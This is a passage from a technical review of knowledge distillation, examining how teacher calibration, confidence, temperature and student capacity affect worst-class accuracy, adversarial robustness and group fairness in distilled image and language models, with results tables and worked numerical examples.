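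| CIFAR-100-LT | Worst-class | 10.33 | 7.32 | 10.32 | 13.18 |

A fairer teacher does give a fairer student if the student trains in the standard way. In all four datasets, students trained this way rank in the same order of fairness as their teachers.

The pattern does not hold once the student trains for its own worst class. On CIFAR-10, the best student came from the standard teacher, although the teacher trained for its worst class was 3.6 points better on its own hardest class. When both teacher and student were trained for their worst class, the student scored 85.14%, about 5 points below its teacher. On CIFAR-100-LT, a teacher that got every test image of its worst class wrong produced a student with 12.28% worst-class accuracy, and a teacher with 10.33% produced one with 13.18%.

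Wang and colleagues report that when the teacher labels the held-out images, the teacher with the best worst-class accuracy did not produce the best worst-class student on CIFAR-10 or any of the three long-tailed datasets. With true labels, that teacher did produce the best student on CIFAR-100-LT and long-tailed TinyImageNet, though both leads are within the variation between runs. The safer conclusion is that a teacher's worst-class accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a student trained for the worst class will do.

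On ImageNet, a teacher trained for the worst class passed on almost none of its advantage on the ten worst classes. This ResNet-18 teacher had a worst-10 accuracy of 17.13%, compared with 11.54% for a standard teacher, but students trained in the standard way scored 10.22% and 10.07%, respectively. Students trained for the worst class did even worse, at 1.18% to 8.32%.

Training only for the worst class also lowers average accuracy. On CIFAR-100-LT, the student that raised worst-class accuracy from 0% to 9.05% had an average accuracy of 33.75%, compared with 43.86% for plain distillation from the same teacher. Wang and colleagues therefore tried weighted mixtures of the balanced and worst-class objectives. With a quarter of the weight on the worst class for both teacher and student, average accuracy was 48.01% and worst-class accuracy was 15.52%, compared with 46.01% and 0% for their plain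 distillation baseline. They chose that mixture by its test results, so its figures are somewhat optimistic. A mixture chosen on held-out images reached 43.94% average accuracy and 14.52% worst-class accuracy.

### A teacher that never predicts "panda"

To explain why an unfair teacher can be useful, Wang and colleagues compare two quantities. One is the worst-class loss that the student measures with the teacher's labels. The other is its true worst-class loss. They prove that the difference between the two is at most

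B × (largest calibration error of any class) + sampling error

where B is the largest possible loss on an image. The sampling error shrinks as the number of images grows, but the calibration error does not. For one class, the calibration error is the average over images of

| teacher's probability ÷ its average − true probability ÷ its average |

Both averages are over all images. Dividing by them removes any constant factor, so a teacher that gives every image half the correct probability of being a panda has no calibration error for pandas. The error depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from being proportional to the correct ones across images.

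Wang and colleagues illustrate this with cats, which make up half of the images, and pandas, which make up a quarter. The teacher's score for "cat" is always twice the true probability, and its score for "panda" is always half. Suppose an image is a panda with probability 0.6 and a cat with probability 0.3. The teacher scores panda at 0.3 and cat at 0.6, so it answers "cat". Its average score is 0.125 for panda and 1 for cat. Dividing each score by its class average gives 2.4 for panda and 0.6 for cat, the same as dividing the true probabilities by the class frequencies, 0.25 and 0.5. The student therefore gets the right information even though the teacher answers "cat".

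These scores cannot be real probabilities, because an average of 1 would require the teacher to be certain of "cat" on every image. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a network might not produce such scores. The point also holds for real probabilities. Suppose all images are cats or pandas, half the images are light and half are dark, and the chance of a panda is 5% in a light image and 40% in a dark one. A teacher that outputs exactly these probabilities has no calibration error, but it always answers "cat", so its accuracy on pandas is 0%. Dividing each class's probability by its average, 0.225 for pandas and 0.775 for cats, changes the answer on dark images to "panda". Accuracy becomes 89% on pandas and 61% on cats, while overall accuracy falls from 77.5% to 67.5%.

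The same example suggests why a fairer teacher can be worse. An ideal balanced teacher has already divided its two probabilities by the class shares, and must then rescale them to sum to 1 for each image. It gives pandas a probability of 0.70 in dark images and 0.15 in light ones, a ratio of about 4.5. The true ratio is 8, so this teacher has a calibration error even with perfect training. In this simple case the student's answers would not change, but its measured class losses would be wrong.

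Wang and colleagues report no calibration errors for the teachers in their experiments, so they did not test whether calibration explains the table. Also, because their result is an upper bound, a low calibration error keeps the two losses close, but a teacher with a high error might still do no harm.

Other evidence links a teacher's calibration to its student's average accuracy. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled 17 teachers into the same small network on CIFAR-100. The teachers' calibration error explained 92% of the variation in student accuracy, while the teachers' accuracy explained 68%. For a second small network, the figures were 90% and 56%. Calibration here has its ordinary meaning, that predictions made with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. The comparison does not cover individual classes.

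### Rerunning AdaAlpha and AdaMargin

Wang and colleagues, who include Lukasik and Menon from *Teacher's pet*, also reran that paper's two remedies. On CIFAR-10-LT, they report a worst-class accuracy of 43.64% for AdaAlpha and 47.52% for AdaMargin, compared with 60.12% for plain distillation. But the table above gives 36.67% for plain distillation on the same dataset.

The supplement to the paper gives the reason. Wang and colleagues got 36.67% by distilling one teacher into ten students, and 60.12% by distilling ten teachers into one student each. The AdaMargin figure comes from the setup with one teacher, so it should be compared with 36.67%, which it beats by about 11 points. AdaAlpha scored 41.90% in that setup, about 5 points better than plain distillation. The supplement also lists the 43.64% figure next to the 60.12% without specifying the setup, so its proper baseline is unclear.

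An unlucky choice of teacher may not be the whole explanation, and some other setting may have differed too. The standard error of 0.56 for the ten-teacher figure implies that single runs varied by only about 1.8 points, so a teacher whose students average 36.67% would be an extreme outlier.

Still, the rerun did not reproduce the gain of about 3 points in average accuracy over plain distillation that Lukasik and colleagues had found for AdaAlpha on CIFAR-100-LT. AdaAlpha averaged 42.52%, compared with 43.86% for plain distillation from one teacher, and the worst class stayed at 0%. Simple class balancing also did much better on CIFAR-10-LT, where a balanced student of the same standard teacher reached 71.23%.

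Both remedies worked much better with a fairer teacher. On CIFAR-10-LT, the worst-class teacher raised AdaAlpha from 41.90% to 71.17% and AdaMargin from 47.52% to 70.33%. Like standard students, their students depended on the teacher for accuracy on rare classes.

### Robust teachers that produce fragile students

Wang and colleagues' guarantee for the student assumes that the student can reproduce its teacher exactly, which a smaller network may be unable to do. The clearest evidence on this problem comes from research on adversarial attacks, where "robust" means resistant to attack.

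An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, often by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, in whatever way most increases the network's loss. Adversarial training, the main defence, finds such a change for every image in the batch at each step and then updates the weights on the altered images. Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on attacked images, often peaks on the test set partway through training and then falls, even as it keeps rising on the training set. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

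Adversarial distillation trains the student on attacked images with a robust teacher's soft labels. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. They distilled wide ResNets, trained by other groups on CIFAR-10, into a ResNet-18. The last column of the table, from their later paper *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), gives each teacher's entropy on images the student cannot learn. Entropy ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 2.3 for equal probabilities on all ten classes.

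| Teacher (layers, width) | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 layers, 16× | 73.71 | 44.07 | 0.872 |
| 70 layers, 16× | 64.20 | 50.94 | 1.582 |
| 28 layers, 10× | 63.38 | 41.08 | 0.198 |
| 34 layers, 10× | 56.94 | 52.21 | 1.906 |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. Ranking the four teachers by entropy gives the exact ranking of their students by robustness. The difference in size between teacher and student does not explain this ranking, since the smallest teacher produced the least robust student and the second-largest produced the second most robust.

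### Images that a small student cannot learn

Lee and Chung trained 60 networks for each student architecture, using six training methods with ten random starting points each. They took each network at its peak robust accuracy and attacked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They call an image unlearnable for that architecture if all 60 networks misclassify its attacked version.

The number of unlearnable images fell as the network grew, from 8,979 for MobileNet-V2 to 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a wide ResNet with 34 layers. A larger network can learn most of these images, so most of them are not faulty. The number also depends on the strength of the attack. For ResNet-18, it was only 38 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels.

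A small network can still memorise these images. Lee and Chung randomly shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 on them together with the other, correctly labelled images. The network fitted nearly all of the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy peaked and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did much more damage. The student evidently learned nothing general from the unlearnable images, whatever their labels.

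Lee and Chung built a theoretical model to show how these images cause overfitting. Each image has one patch with a useful feature, and its other patches are random noise. Most images have a feature that the student can learn. A few have a different feature, which the student's weights cannot respond to at all. Two teachers are equally good on the learnable images. One cannot use the second feature either, so it gives each class a probability of 0.5 on the unlearnable images. The other can use it and is confident and correct. Training then proceeds as follows:

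1. The student learns the first feature, and its loss on the learnable images becomes small.
2. On an unlearnable image, the student starts out near 0.5 for each class. The correction to its score is proportional to the teacher's probability minus its own.
3. With the uncertain teacher, that difference is about 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the student hardly changes.
4. With the confident teacher, it is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The student cannot use the second feature, so it reduces the loss by memorising the noise in that image.
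5. An attacker can then add a little of the memorised noise to a new image and overwhelm the feature that the student did learn.

Lee and Chung prove that robust test error on learnable images approaches zero with the uncertain teacher, at least for a training period longer than memorisation takes. With the confident teacher, it is at least about 50%, no better than guessing. Training on one-hot labels, which are as confident as labels can be, fails in the same way, so in this model the confident teacher does no more harm than ordinary labels. The problem comes from the student's limited capacity, and the uncertain teacher's labels prevent it.

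The proof assumes the mismatch, since it forbids the student from using the second feature. It also assumes that few images are unlearnable and that the noise has far more dimensions than there are images. Its test error covers only learnable images.

### Testing the theory and choosing a teacher

Lee and Chung tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 by replacing up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As the share rose, robust overfitting got worse in a ResNet-18 trained on one-hot labels and in a student of the confident 28-layer teacher. A student of the uncertain 34-layer teacher had stable robust test accuracy even at 20%. This student's robust accuracy on training images levelled off below 100%, which suggests that it did not fit the unlearnable ones.

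In their 2025 paper, Lee and Chung tested confidence more directly by mixing increasing amounts of the true label into the 70-layer teacher's soft labels. The students' predictions under attack became steadily less consistent across training sets, and overfitting got worse. Lowering the mixing weight α was therefore harmful, as it was with the debiased teachers on Waterbirds.

The practical remedy is to choose a teacher that is uncertain about the images its student cannot learn. Training 60 networks to find those images would take a lot of compute, so Lee and Chung use the images that a single adversarially trained network gets wrong at its peak performance. Across 19 public teachers, the teacher's average entropy on these images correlated above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, while the teacher's own robust accuracy did not help predict the student's.

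The result held for five methods of adversarial distillation. Students of a teacher with an entropy of 0.059 averaged 40.68% robust accuracy, which had fallen 7.23 points from its peak under a weaker attack. Students of a teacher with an entropy of 1.882 averaged 50.59%, with a fall of only 0.53 points, although this more uncertain teacher was less robust than the other (57.71% against 66.10%). Both sets of students had about the same accuracy on unaltered images.

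If no better teacher is available, the 2025 paper proposes giving less weight to training images on which an attack on the student does not affect the teacher. The teacher tends to be overconfident on these images.

The advice conflicts with the calibration theorem. Under Wang and colleagues' standard, a large teacher that is confident and right about a difficult image is ideal, but under Lee and Chung's it is harmful if the student cannot learn that image. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) proposes training teachers to be more uncertain only where their own knowledge is limited. This would not fully settle the conflict, because the student may be unable to learn an image that the teacher knows well.

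Uncertain teachers may also be bad for small groups, because they help the student by letting it ignore images it cannot learn. If those images come mostly from one class or minority group, average robust accuracy could rise without any gain for that group, much as extra shrinkage helped the majority and hurt the minority in the ridge example. Lee and Chung report only averages, so this is a conjecture.

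### Robustness class by class

Robust accuracy differs greatly between classes. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* that both adversarial training and adversarial distillation give strong robustness on easy classes and weak robustness on hard ones. To bring the student's class errors closer together, they make the soft labels softer for some classes than for others.

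Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FERD*, compared teachers and students class by class when the original training images were unavailable and a generator network made synthetic images for the student to learn from. The teacher was a 34-layer wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. With five existing methods, students were strong and weak on the same classes as the teacher, and Li and colleagues report that the differences between classes grew during distillation. The generators were meant to produce equal numbers of images for every class, so class imbalance does not explain the pattern. But the students were smaller than the teacher and learned from synthetic images, and the study did not compare them with small networks trained on one-hot labels, so it cannot separate the capacity effect from the label effect.

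FERD, the proposed remedy, attacks synthetic images, calculates the teacher's average margin on each class, and generates more images of the classes with low margins. The least robust class received a sampling weight of 0.314, compared with 0.1 under equal sampling. FERD also spreads its attacks over many wrong classes, because attacks on a given class tended to produce some wrong answers far more often than others.

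The next table compares FERD with the best existing method under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Student | Method | Average | Worst class | Average minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Best existing | 36.37 | 18.50 | 17.87 |
| ResNet-18 | FERD | 39.33 | 19.60 | 19.73 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Best existing | 32.60 | 13.70 | 18.90 |
| MobileNet-V2 | FERD | 38.02 | 20.10 | 17.92 |

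FERD improved the worst class for both students, but for ResNet-18 the average rose more, so the gap between them widened. Li and colleagues measure fairness by the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their mean, which fell from 0.369 to 0.337 for ResNet-18. Nearly all of that drop came from the higher mean, because the standard deviation only fell from about 13.4 to 13.3 points.

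Generating more images of weak classes had a clearer effect in a separate test on ResNet-18. It raised worst-class accuracy from 63.8% to 68.2% on unaltered images and from 34.6% to 38.6% under a standard attack. Average accuracy changed by less than a point in either case.

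## Balanced classes and the effect of temperature

Unequal class sizes cannot explain every uneven effect of distillation, because accuracy also changes unevenly across classes with the same number of images. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou measured these changes on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, and on two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also varied the temperature, which was fixed in most of the experiments described so far.

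For each pair of architectures, they trained five teachers, five small networks on one-hot labels, and five distilled students at each temperature. They set α to 0.8 and raised T from 2 to 10, then to 20, 30 and 40. They used the t-test described earlier to compare each class's accuracy, relative to overall accuracy, between the distilled students and the one-hot networks, and then between the students and the teachers.

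### How many classes change

The table shows how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the test flagged for two teacher-student pairs. One pair has a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, and the other has a large vision transformer, ViT-Base, as the teacher and a small one, TinyViT, as the student.

| Temperature | ResNet-18 vs one-hot network | ResNet-18 vs teacher | TinyViT vs one-hot network | TinyViT vs teacher |
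|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 314 | 83 | 397 |
| 5 | 190 | 218 | 215 | 206 |
| 10 | 408 | 86 | 426 | 78 |
| 20 | 427 | 77 | 447 | 69 |
| 40 | 223 | 238 | 276 | 244 |

As T rises to 20, the student's pattern of strong and weak classes becomes less like the one-hot network's and more like the teacher's. Above T = 20, this trend reverses. At T = 10, the ResNet-18 student differed from its teacher in only 86 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance, although it was still 5.3 points less accurate overall.

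The paper's headline claim that distillation significantly affects up to 41% of classes matches the 408 classes at T = 10. The paper's discussion attributes the 41% to the comparison with the teacher, but the 408 count comes from the comparison with the one-hot network. The share for TinyViT was slightly higher, at 44.7% with T = 20.

The test flagged a smaller share of classes on smaller datasets. In comparisons with the one-hot network, it flagged 49 of the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes at T = 10, and 22 or 14 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, depending on the architecture. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN it never flagged more than one class at a time. Over these two datasets and the nine temperatures from 2 to 10, it flagged 9 of 180 comparisons with the one-hot network, which is exactly the 5% that chance would produce. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou nevertheless treat those single classes as evidence of an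 uneven effect.

As with pruning, a flagged class may have gained accuracy, and it can count as a loser even if its accuracy did not fall. The ResNet-18's overall accuracy rose from 68.64% with one-hot labels to 70.83% at T = 10, so a class at 60% had to reach 61.9% to improve in proportion.

The paper does not report how many of the 408 classes gained or the accuracy of the worst ones, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the harm that Lukasik and colleagues found on ImageNet's ten worst classes at T = 0.9.

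### Demographic parity and equalized odds

ImageNet and CIFAR-100 have no demographic annotations, so Mohammadshahi and Ioannou used other datasets to measure fairness between groups. They report two standard measures, both of which are zero when the groups are treated identically:

- The demographic parity difference (DPD) is the highest share of positive predictions in any group minus the lowest.
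- The equalized odds difference (EOD) uses the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model finds, and the false positive rate. It takes the difference between the highest and lowest group for each rate, and keeps the larger of the two differences.

A hypothetical classifier decides whether the person in a photograph is smiling. Young people appear in 78% of the photographs, and half of the people in each age group are smiling. All figures are percentages.

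| Model | Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Predicted smiling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | Young | 96 | 12 | 54 | 92 |
| One-hot labels | Older | 88 | 6 | 47 | 91 |
| Distilled | Young | 95 | 9 | 52 | 93 |
| Distilled | Older | 89 | 10 | 49.5 | 89.5 |

Distillation lowers the DPD from 7 points (54 − 47) to 2.5 and the EOD from 8 points (the difference in true positive rates) to 6. Average accuracy rises from 91.8% to 92.2%, but accuracy on older people falls by 1.5 points, and the accuracy gap widens from 1 point to 3.5. The one-hot model was almost equally accurate on the two groups, but its error rates differed because its errors were mostly missed smiles for older people and mostly false alarms for young people.

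When every group has the same share of actual positives, the accuracy gap cannot exceed the EOD. A falling EOD therefore lowers the maximum possible gap, but the actual gap can still grow within that limit, as it does here.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou acknowledge another weakness of the DPD. If people in one group smile more often, a perfect classifier has a DPD above zero, and a model can lower it by making mistakes. A classifier that labels everyone as smiling scores zero, the best possible value, on both measures.

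### Fairness scores at different temperatures

The next table shows results from three of the paper's tests. In the CelebA tests, a ResNet-18 learned from a ResNet-50 to detect smiles or eyeglasses, and the groups compared were young and older people. In Trifeature, a set of artificial images, the network must recognise a shape, and the shape's colour stands in for a demographic attribute. Values are in points, and lower is fairer.

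| Test | Measure | Teacher | Small model, one-hot labels | Distilled, T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | EOD | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 4.98 | 6.05 |
| CelebA, smiling | DPD | 9.41 | 10.60 | 9.97 | 8.86 | 10.12 |
| CelebA, eyeglasses | EOD | 1.18 | 1.76 | 1.69 | 1.42 | 1.71 |
| CelebA, eyeglasses | DPD | 2.14 | 3.21 | 2.73 | 2.05 | 2.95 |
| Trifeature, shape | EOD | 0.00 | 2.81 | 1.67 | 1.01 | 1.85 |
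| Trifeature, shape | DPD | 3.64 | 4.12 | 3.75 | 3.10 | 3.86 |

The distilled students scored better than the one-hot model at every temperature. Both measures improved as T rose to 10, apart from small reversals, and then worsened. By T = 40, the EOD for smile detection had almost returned to the one-hot model's value.

In these tests, the students beat their teachers only on DPD. They did so from T = 4 to T = 20 for smile detection, from T = 2 to T = 30 for shapes, and only at T = 10 for eyeglasses. The shape result shows that a lower DPD can mean little. The shape teacher classified every test image correctly, so its DPD of 3.64 comes entirely from shapes being unevenly spread over the colours in the test set. A student that got about 7% of the images wrong had a lower DPD and so counts as fairer by that measure.

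Part of the DPD for smile detection also comes from a real difference in how often the two age groups smile. If they smiled equally often, the DPD could not exceed the EOD. The teacher's DPD is 4.7 points higher than its EOD, so the groups' shares of people smiling must differ by at least 4.7 points.

On HateXplain, a set of social media posts that the model classifies as toxic or not, a student did have a lower EOD than its teacher. The teacher was BERT and the student was its smaller version, DistilBERT. With groups defined by whether a post concerned gender, the EOD was 1.63 for the teacher, 4.79 for the one-hot model and 1.28 for the student at T = 9, and the student's EOD was lower than the teacher's from T = 8. With groups defined by race, the student's EOD at T = 9 was 2.99, above the teacher's 1.13 but below the one-hot model's 6.41.

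In all of these tests, the teacher was fairer than the small one-hot model on both measures. For smile detection, the small model's EOD was 1.42 points above the teacher's, and distillation at T = 10 closed 1.13 points of that gap. The simplest explanation of the trend is therefore that a student trained at a higher temperature resembles its teacher more, as the ImageNet counts suggest. If so, a higher temperature might make a student less fair when the teacher is less fair than the small model. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou did not test such a case.

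They report overall accuracy for each model, but no accuracy or error rates for separate groups. On smile detection, overall accuracy rose from 92.03% for the one-hot model to 92.57% at T = 10. Both age groups could have gained, or accuracy for older people could have fallen, as in the invented example.

They also measured individual fairness, meaning whether similar inputs get similar outputs. The score is the average difference between two outputs divided by the distance between the inputs, so lower is better. On CelebA it fell from 0.124 for the one-hot model to 0.070 at T = 10, while the teacher scored 0.041. A model that gives every input the same output would score zero, so some of the improvement could come from less varied predictions.

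### What softening does to a wrong label

Suppose a teacher scores an example from a rare class, giving 6 to a common class and 4 to the true class. At temperature T = 1, the two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. At T = 4 they are 0.62 and 0.38, and at T = 40 they are 0.51 and 0.49. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together, but the wrong class still has the higher one.

If the student's scores are not softened, the soft and one-hot labels blend as described earlier. With α = 0.8, the true class gets a weight of 0.30 at T = 1 and 0.502 at T = 4, which is just enough for the blended label to favor the correct class.

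But Mohammadshahi and Ioannou soften the student's scores too, as Hinton and colleagues did. The soft-label term is then lowest when the student reproduces the teacher's two-point difference in scores, at any temperature. The outcome depends on whether the loss multiplies that term by T². The table shows the probability that a student would assign to the true class if it could fit this one image freely, with α = 0.8.

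| Temperature | Teacher's label for the true class | Student, with the T² factor | Student, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.95 |

With the factor, raising the temperature makes the student slightly more wrong, even though the label looks milder. Without the factor, the student gets the right answer at T = 4, mainly because the teacher has lost most of its influence.

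The loss formula in the paper has no T² factor, but the teacher's influence does not seem to have weakened as the temperature rose, since the students grew more like their teachers up to T = 20. The softer wrong label may therefore not be the reason that fairness improved. The information that softened outputs give about similarities between classes, as with the handwritten digits, may matter more.

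### Other evidence on temperature

In the closest independent check, which measured group accuracy directly, Kenfack and colleagues distilled five ResNet-50 teachers into a ResNet-18 at temperatures from 1 to 10. Worst-group accuracy could improve as the temperature rose, then levelled off or fell from about T = 10 on Waterbirds and T = 8 on CelebA hair colour. They say this agrees with Mohammadshahi and Ioannou. The result supports using a moderately high temperature rather than a low one, but it doesn't support distillation over training on one-hot labels. In their main experiments, at T = 4, distillation from ordinary teachers lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets.

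The reversal at extreme temperatures may depend on how long the student trains. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou attribute it to soft labels becoming almost uniform and so carrying little information. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, tried temperatures up to 40 and found that values of 10 or more often worked best when students trained for hundreds of passes through the data. Their teachers were trained on ImageNet, then briefly on the target dataset. Students did worse when Frank and Davis gave all the wrong classes equal probability, so the tiny differences between those classes in nearly uniform labels still carried useful information.

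With stochastic gradient descent and short training, however, low temperatures did better, and teachers trained from scratch often worked best at T = 1. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained their ResNets with that optimiser for 100 epochs. Frank and Davis report only average accuracy, so their results do not show whether extreme temperatures would also help the weakest classes.

Studies disagree even on how temperature affects average accuracy. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) also distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and found lower accuracy at T = 2 than at T = 1. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou did not try T = 1 on ImageNet, but their student's accuracy rose almost steadily from T = 2 to T = 10.

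How the teacher was trained also matters. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) used a teacher trained with label smoothing, which moves a little of each one-hot label's weight to the wrong classes. Raising T from 1 to 3 lowered the student's accuracy on most of the 13 ImageNet classes examined. The paper selected those classes to study this effect, so they may not be typical.

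Using a single temperature for all classes may also be the wrong choice. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on attacked CIFAR-10 images with smoothed labels. When they moved 20% of each label's weight to the wrong classes, robust accuracy on the two hardest classes was 24.2% and 30.9%. When they moved 5% for hard classes and 35% for easy ones, those figures rose to 30.2% and 39.1%, and average robust accuracy did not fall.

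Their distillation method applies the same idea by lowering the temperature for classes on which the student does badly. In the smoothing test, though, every label gave the true class the highest probability. If a teacher misclassifies an example from a hard class, a lower temperature puts even more probability on the wrong class.

### Fairness in other distilled models

Recent comparisons between students and teachers give mixed results on whether distillation makes models fairer. They do not separate the capacity effect from the label effect or isolate the effect of temperature.

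In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), the effect of distillation on subgroup gaps depended on the type of student and the measure used. On average over eight datasets, students built from decision trees had a DPD 1.3 points lower than their teachers' and an EOD 1.4 points lower. Small neural network students had a DPD 3.4 points lower but an EOD 4.1 points higher, so they would have looked better than the trees if judged by DPD alone.

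*Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) reports the reverse of the invented smile example. On the UCI Adult income data, the EOD between racial groups widened from 43.1 points for the teacher to 49.0 for the student, although the true positive rate rose for every group. Some groups may have had as few as 20 people in the test set, so a few changed answers could account for much of the difference. Between men and women, the EOD narrowed from 9.3 to 8.0 points.

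Capetz, Sun and Subramonian distilled networks that use the connections between data points into simpler ones that do not (*Fairness Implications of GNN-to-MLP Knowledge Distillation*). Fairness generally got worse on both synthetic and real data.

In the Whisper results described earlier, demographic gaps narrowed while every group's error rate rose. Those gaps were measured as the worst-served group's error rate divided by the best-served group's. If the two rates rose from 20% and 10% to 28% and 15%, the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.87 while the difference grew from 10 points to 13. The widening in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* was concentrated in one teacher-student pair, between ethnic groups, and appeared at every numerical precision tested.

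## Compressed language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Distillation can therefore work as it does for photographs, with the student training on the teacher's probabilities at every position. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) describes the typical loss as having two parts, one for predicting the real text and one for matching the teacher, like the earlier mixture of one-hot and soft labels.

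A language model can also write training data, which a classifier cannot do. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher writes texts and the student trains on them as if a person had written them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), teachers with 8 billion parameters answered 5,000 questions from each task dataset, and students with 1 to 3 billion parameters learned to reproduce the answers without seeing the teachers' probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each position, so the student is corrected where it tends to make mistakes.

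The way text is generated from the teacher could affect the student's accuracy on small groups. If the teacher gives "soda" a probability of 0.7 and the regional word "pop" 0.3, a student that matches those probabilities learns both words, as does a student trained on text sampled at random from the teacher. But if the teacher always outputs its most likely word, "pop" never appears in the student's training data. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) suggests that a similar problem occurs in translation, where searching for the most probable sentence limits the vocabulary in the student's training data, and proposes sampling instead.

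Text written by the teacher also has no human label to blend in, so every mistake reaches the student as a one-hot label.

### Standard tests and hard tests

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compared BERT with smaller versions of it on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), whether evidence supports a claim (FEVER), and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). Each task has a standard test and a hard test on which common shortcuts fail. In the hard MultiNLI test, for example, two sentences can share nearly all their words even though one does not follow from the other.

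The distilled models were DistilBERT and MiniLM, which learned from BERT during pretraining, before any training on these tasks. Du and colleagues also tested two undistilled models of the same size, one made of BERT's first six layers and the other a six-layer model pretrained from scratch. They then trained every model on the human labels for each task. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs, with FEVER's two hard tests combined into one figure and QQP's two combined into another.

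| Model | MultiNLI standard | MultiNLI hard | FEVER standard | FEVER hard | QQP standard | QQP hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (109 million weights) | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 61.7 | 90.9 | 47.8 |
| DistilBERT (66 million) | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 56.2 | 89.9 | 47.0 |
| MiniLM (66 million) | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 57.1 | 89.9 | 45.6 |
| First six layers of BERT (66 million) | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 56.5 | 90.0 | 44.9 |
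| Six layers from scratch (66 million) | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 58.7 | 90.0 | 45.4 |
| BERT, 40% sparsity (65 million) | 84.0 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 60.6 | 90.5 | 45.5 |
| BERT, 70% sparsity (33 million) | 81.8 | 52.2 | 85.9 | 60.0 | 89.5 | 44.3 |

DistilBERT scored 1.9 points lower than BERT on the standard MultiNLI test and 8.6 points lower on the hard one. Pruning BERT to 40% sparsity lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the standard test and 5.1 on the hard one. A model that always answers "follows" scores 50% on the hard test, so the small models had lost almost all of BERT's advantage over that shortcut.

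Du and colleagues conclude that distillation itself contributes to the damage, because the distilled models had a larger relative drop from standard to hard tests than the two undistilled ones. But the difference is small. They divide each model's relative drop by BERT's, and the average over the three tasks is 1.16 for both distilled models, 1.155 for the first six layers of BERT and 1.13 for the model trained from scratch.

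The capacity and label effects show the same pattern in percentage points. Here the gap is standard accuracy minus hard accuracy, and the baseline is the model trained from scratch. The capacity effect widened the gap on every task, by 5.0 points on MultiNLI, 2.6 on FEVER and 1.5 on QQP. For DistilBERT, the label effect widened it by 1.7 points on MultiNLI and 1.2 on FEVER but narrowed it by 1.7 on QQP. For MiniLM, the label effect widened it by 2.3 points on MultiNLI, left it unchanged on FEVER and narrowed it by 0.3 on QQP. Most of the lost robustness therefore came with the smaller size, as Cheng and colleagues also found with debiased teachers.

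### Softer labels for easy examples

To explain the losses, Du and colleagues divide the standard MultiNLI test into easy examples, which a model can answer with a shortcut, and hard ones. Pruned models were 16.1 points less accurate on the hard examples at 40% sparsity and 22.7 points less at 85%. In their account, compressed models overfit the easy examples, answer them overconfidently and generalise poorly to the hard ones.

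Their remedy makes the teacher's labels less confident on easy examples:

1. Prune BERT to five levels of sparsity between 20% and 85%, and record each training example's loss at every level.
2. Calculate the variance of the five losses. A low variance suggests that the example is easy, since pruning barely affects it.
3. Convert the variance to a difficulty *d* between a chosen minimum and 1, where 1 is the hardest.
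4. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities for the example to the power *d*, and rescale them to sum to 1.
5. Train the compressed model with a mixing weight of 0.9 on these labels.

Step 4 is the same as using a temperature of 1/*d*. The minimum *d* for MultiNLI was 0.5, so the easiest examples got a temperature of 2 and the hardest kept the teacher's original probabilities. At *d* = 0.5, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. Zhao, Chen and colleagues later did something similar for whole classes of images, softening the labels of easy classes more than those of hard ones.

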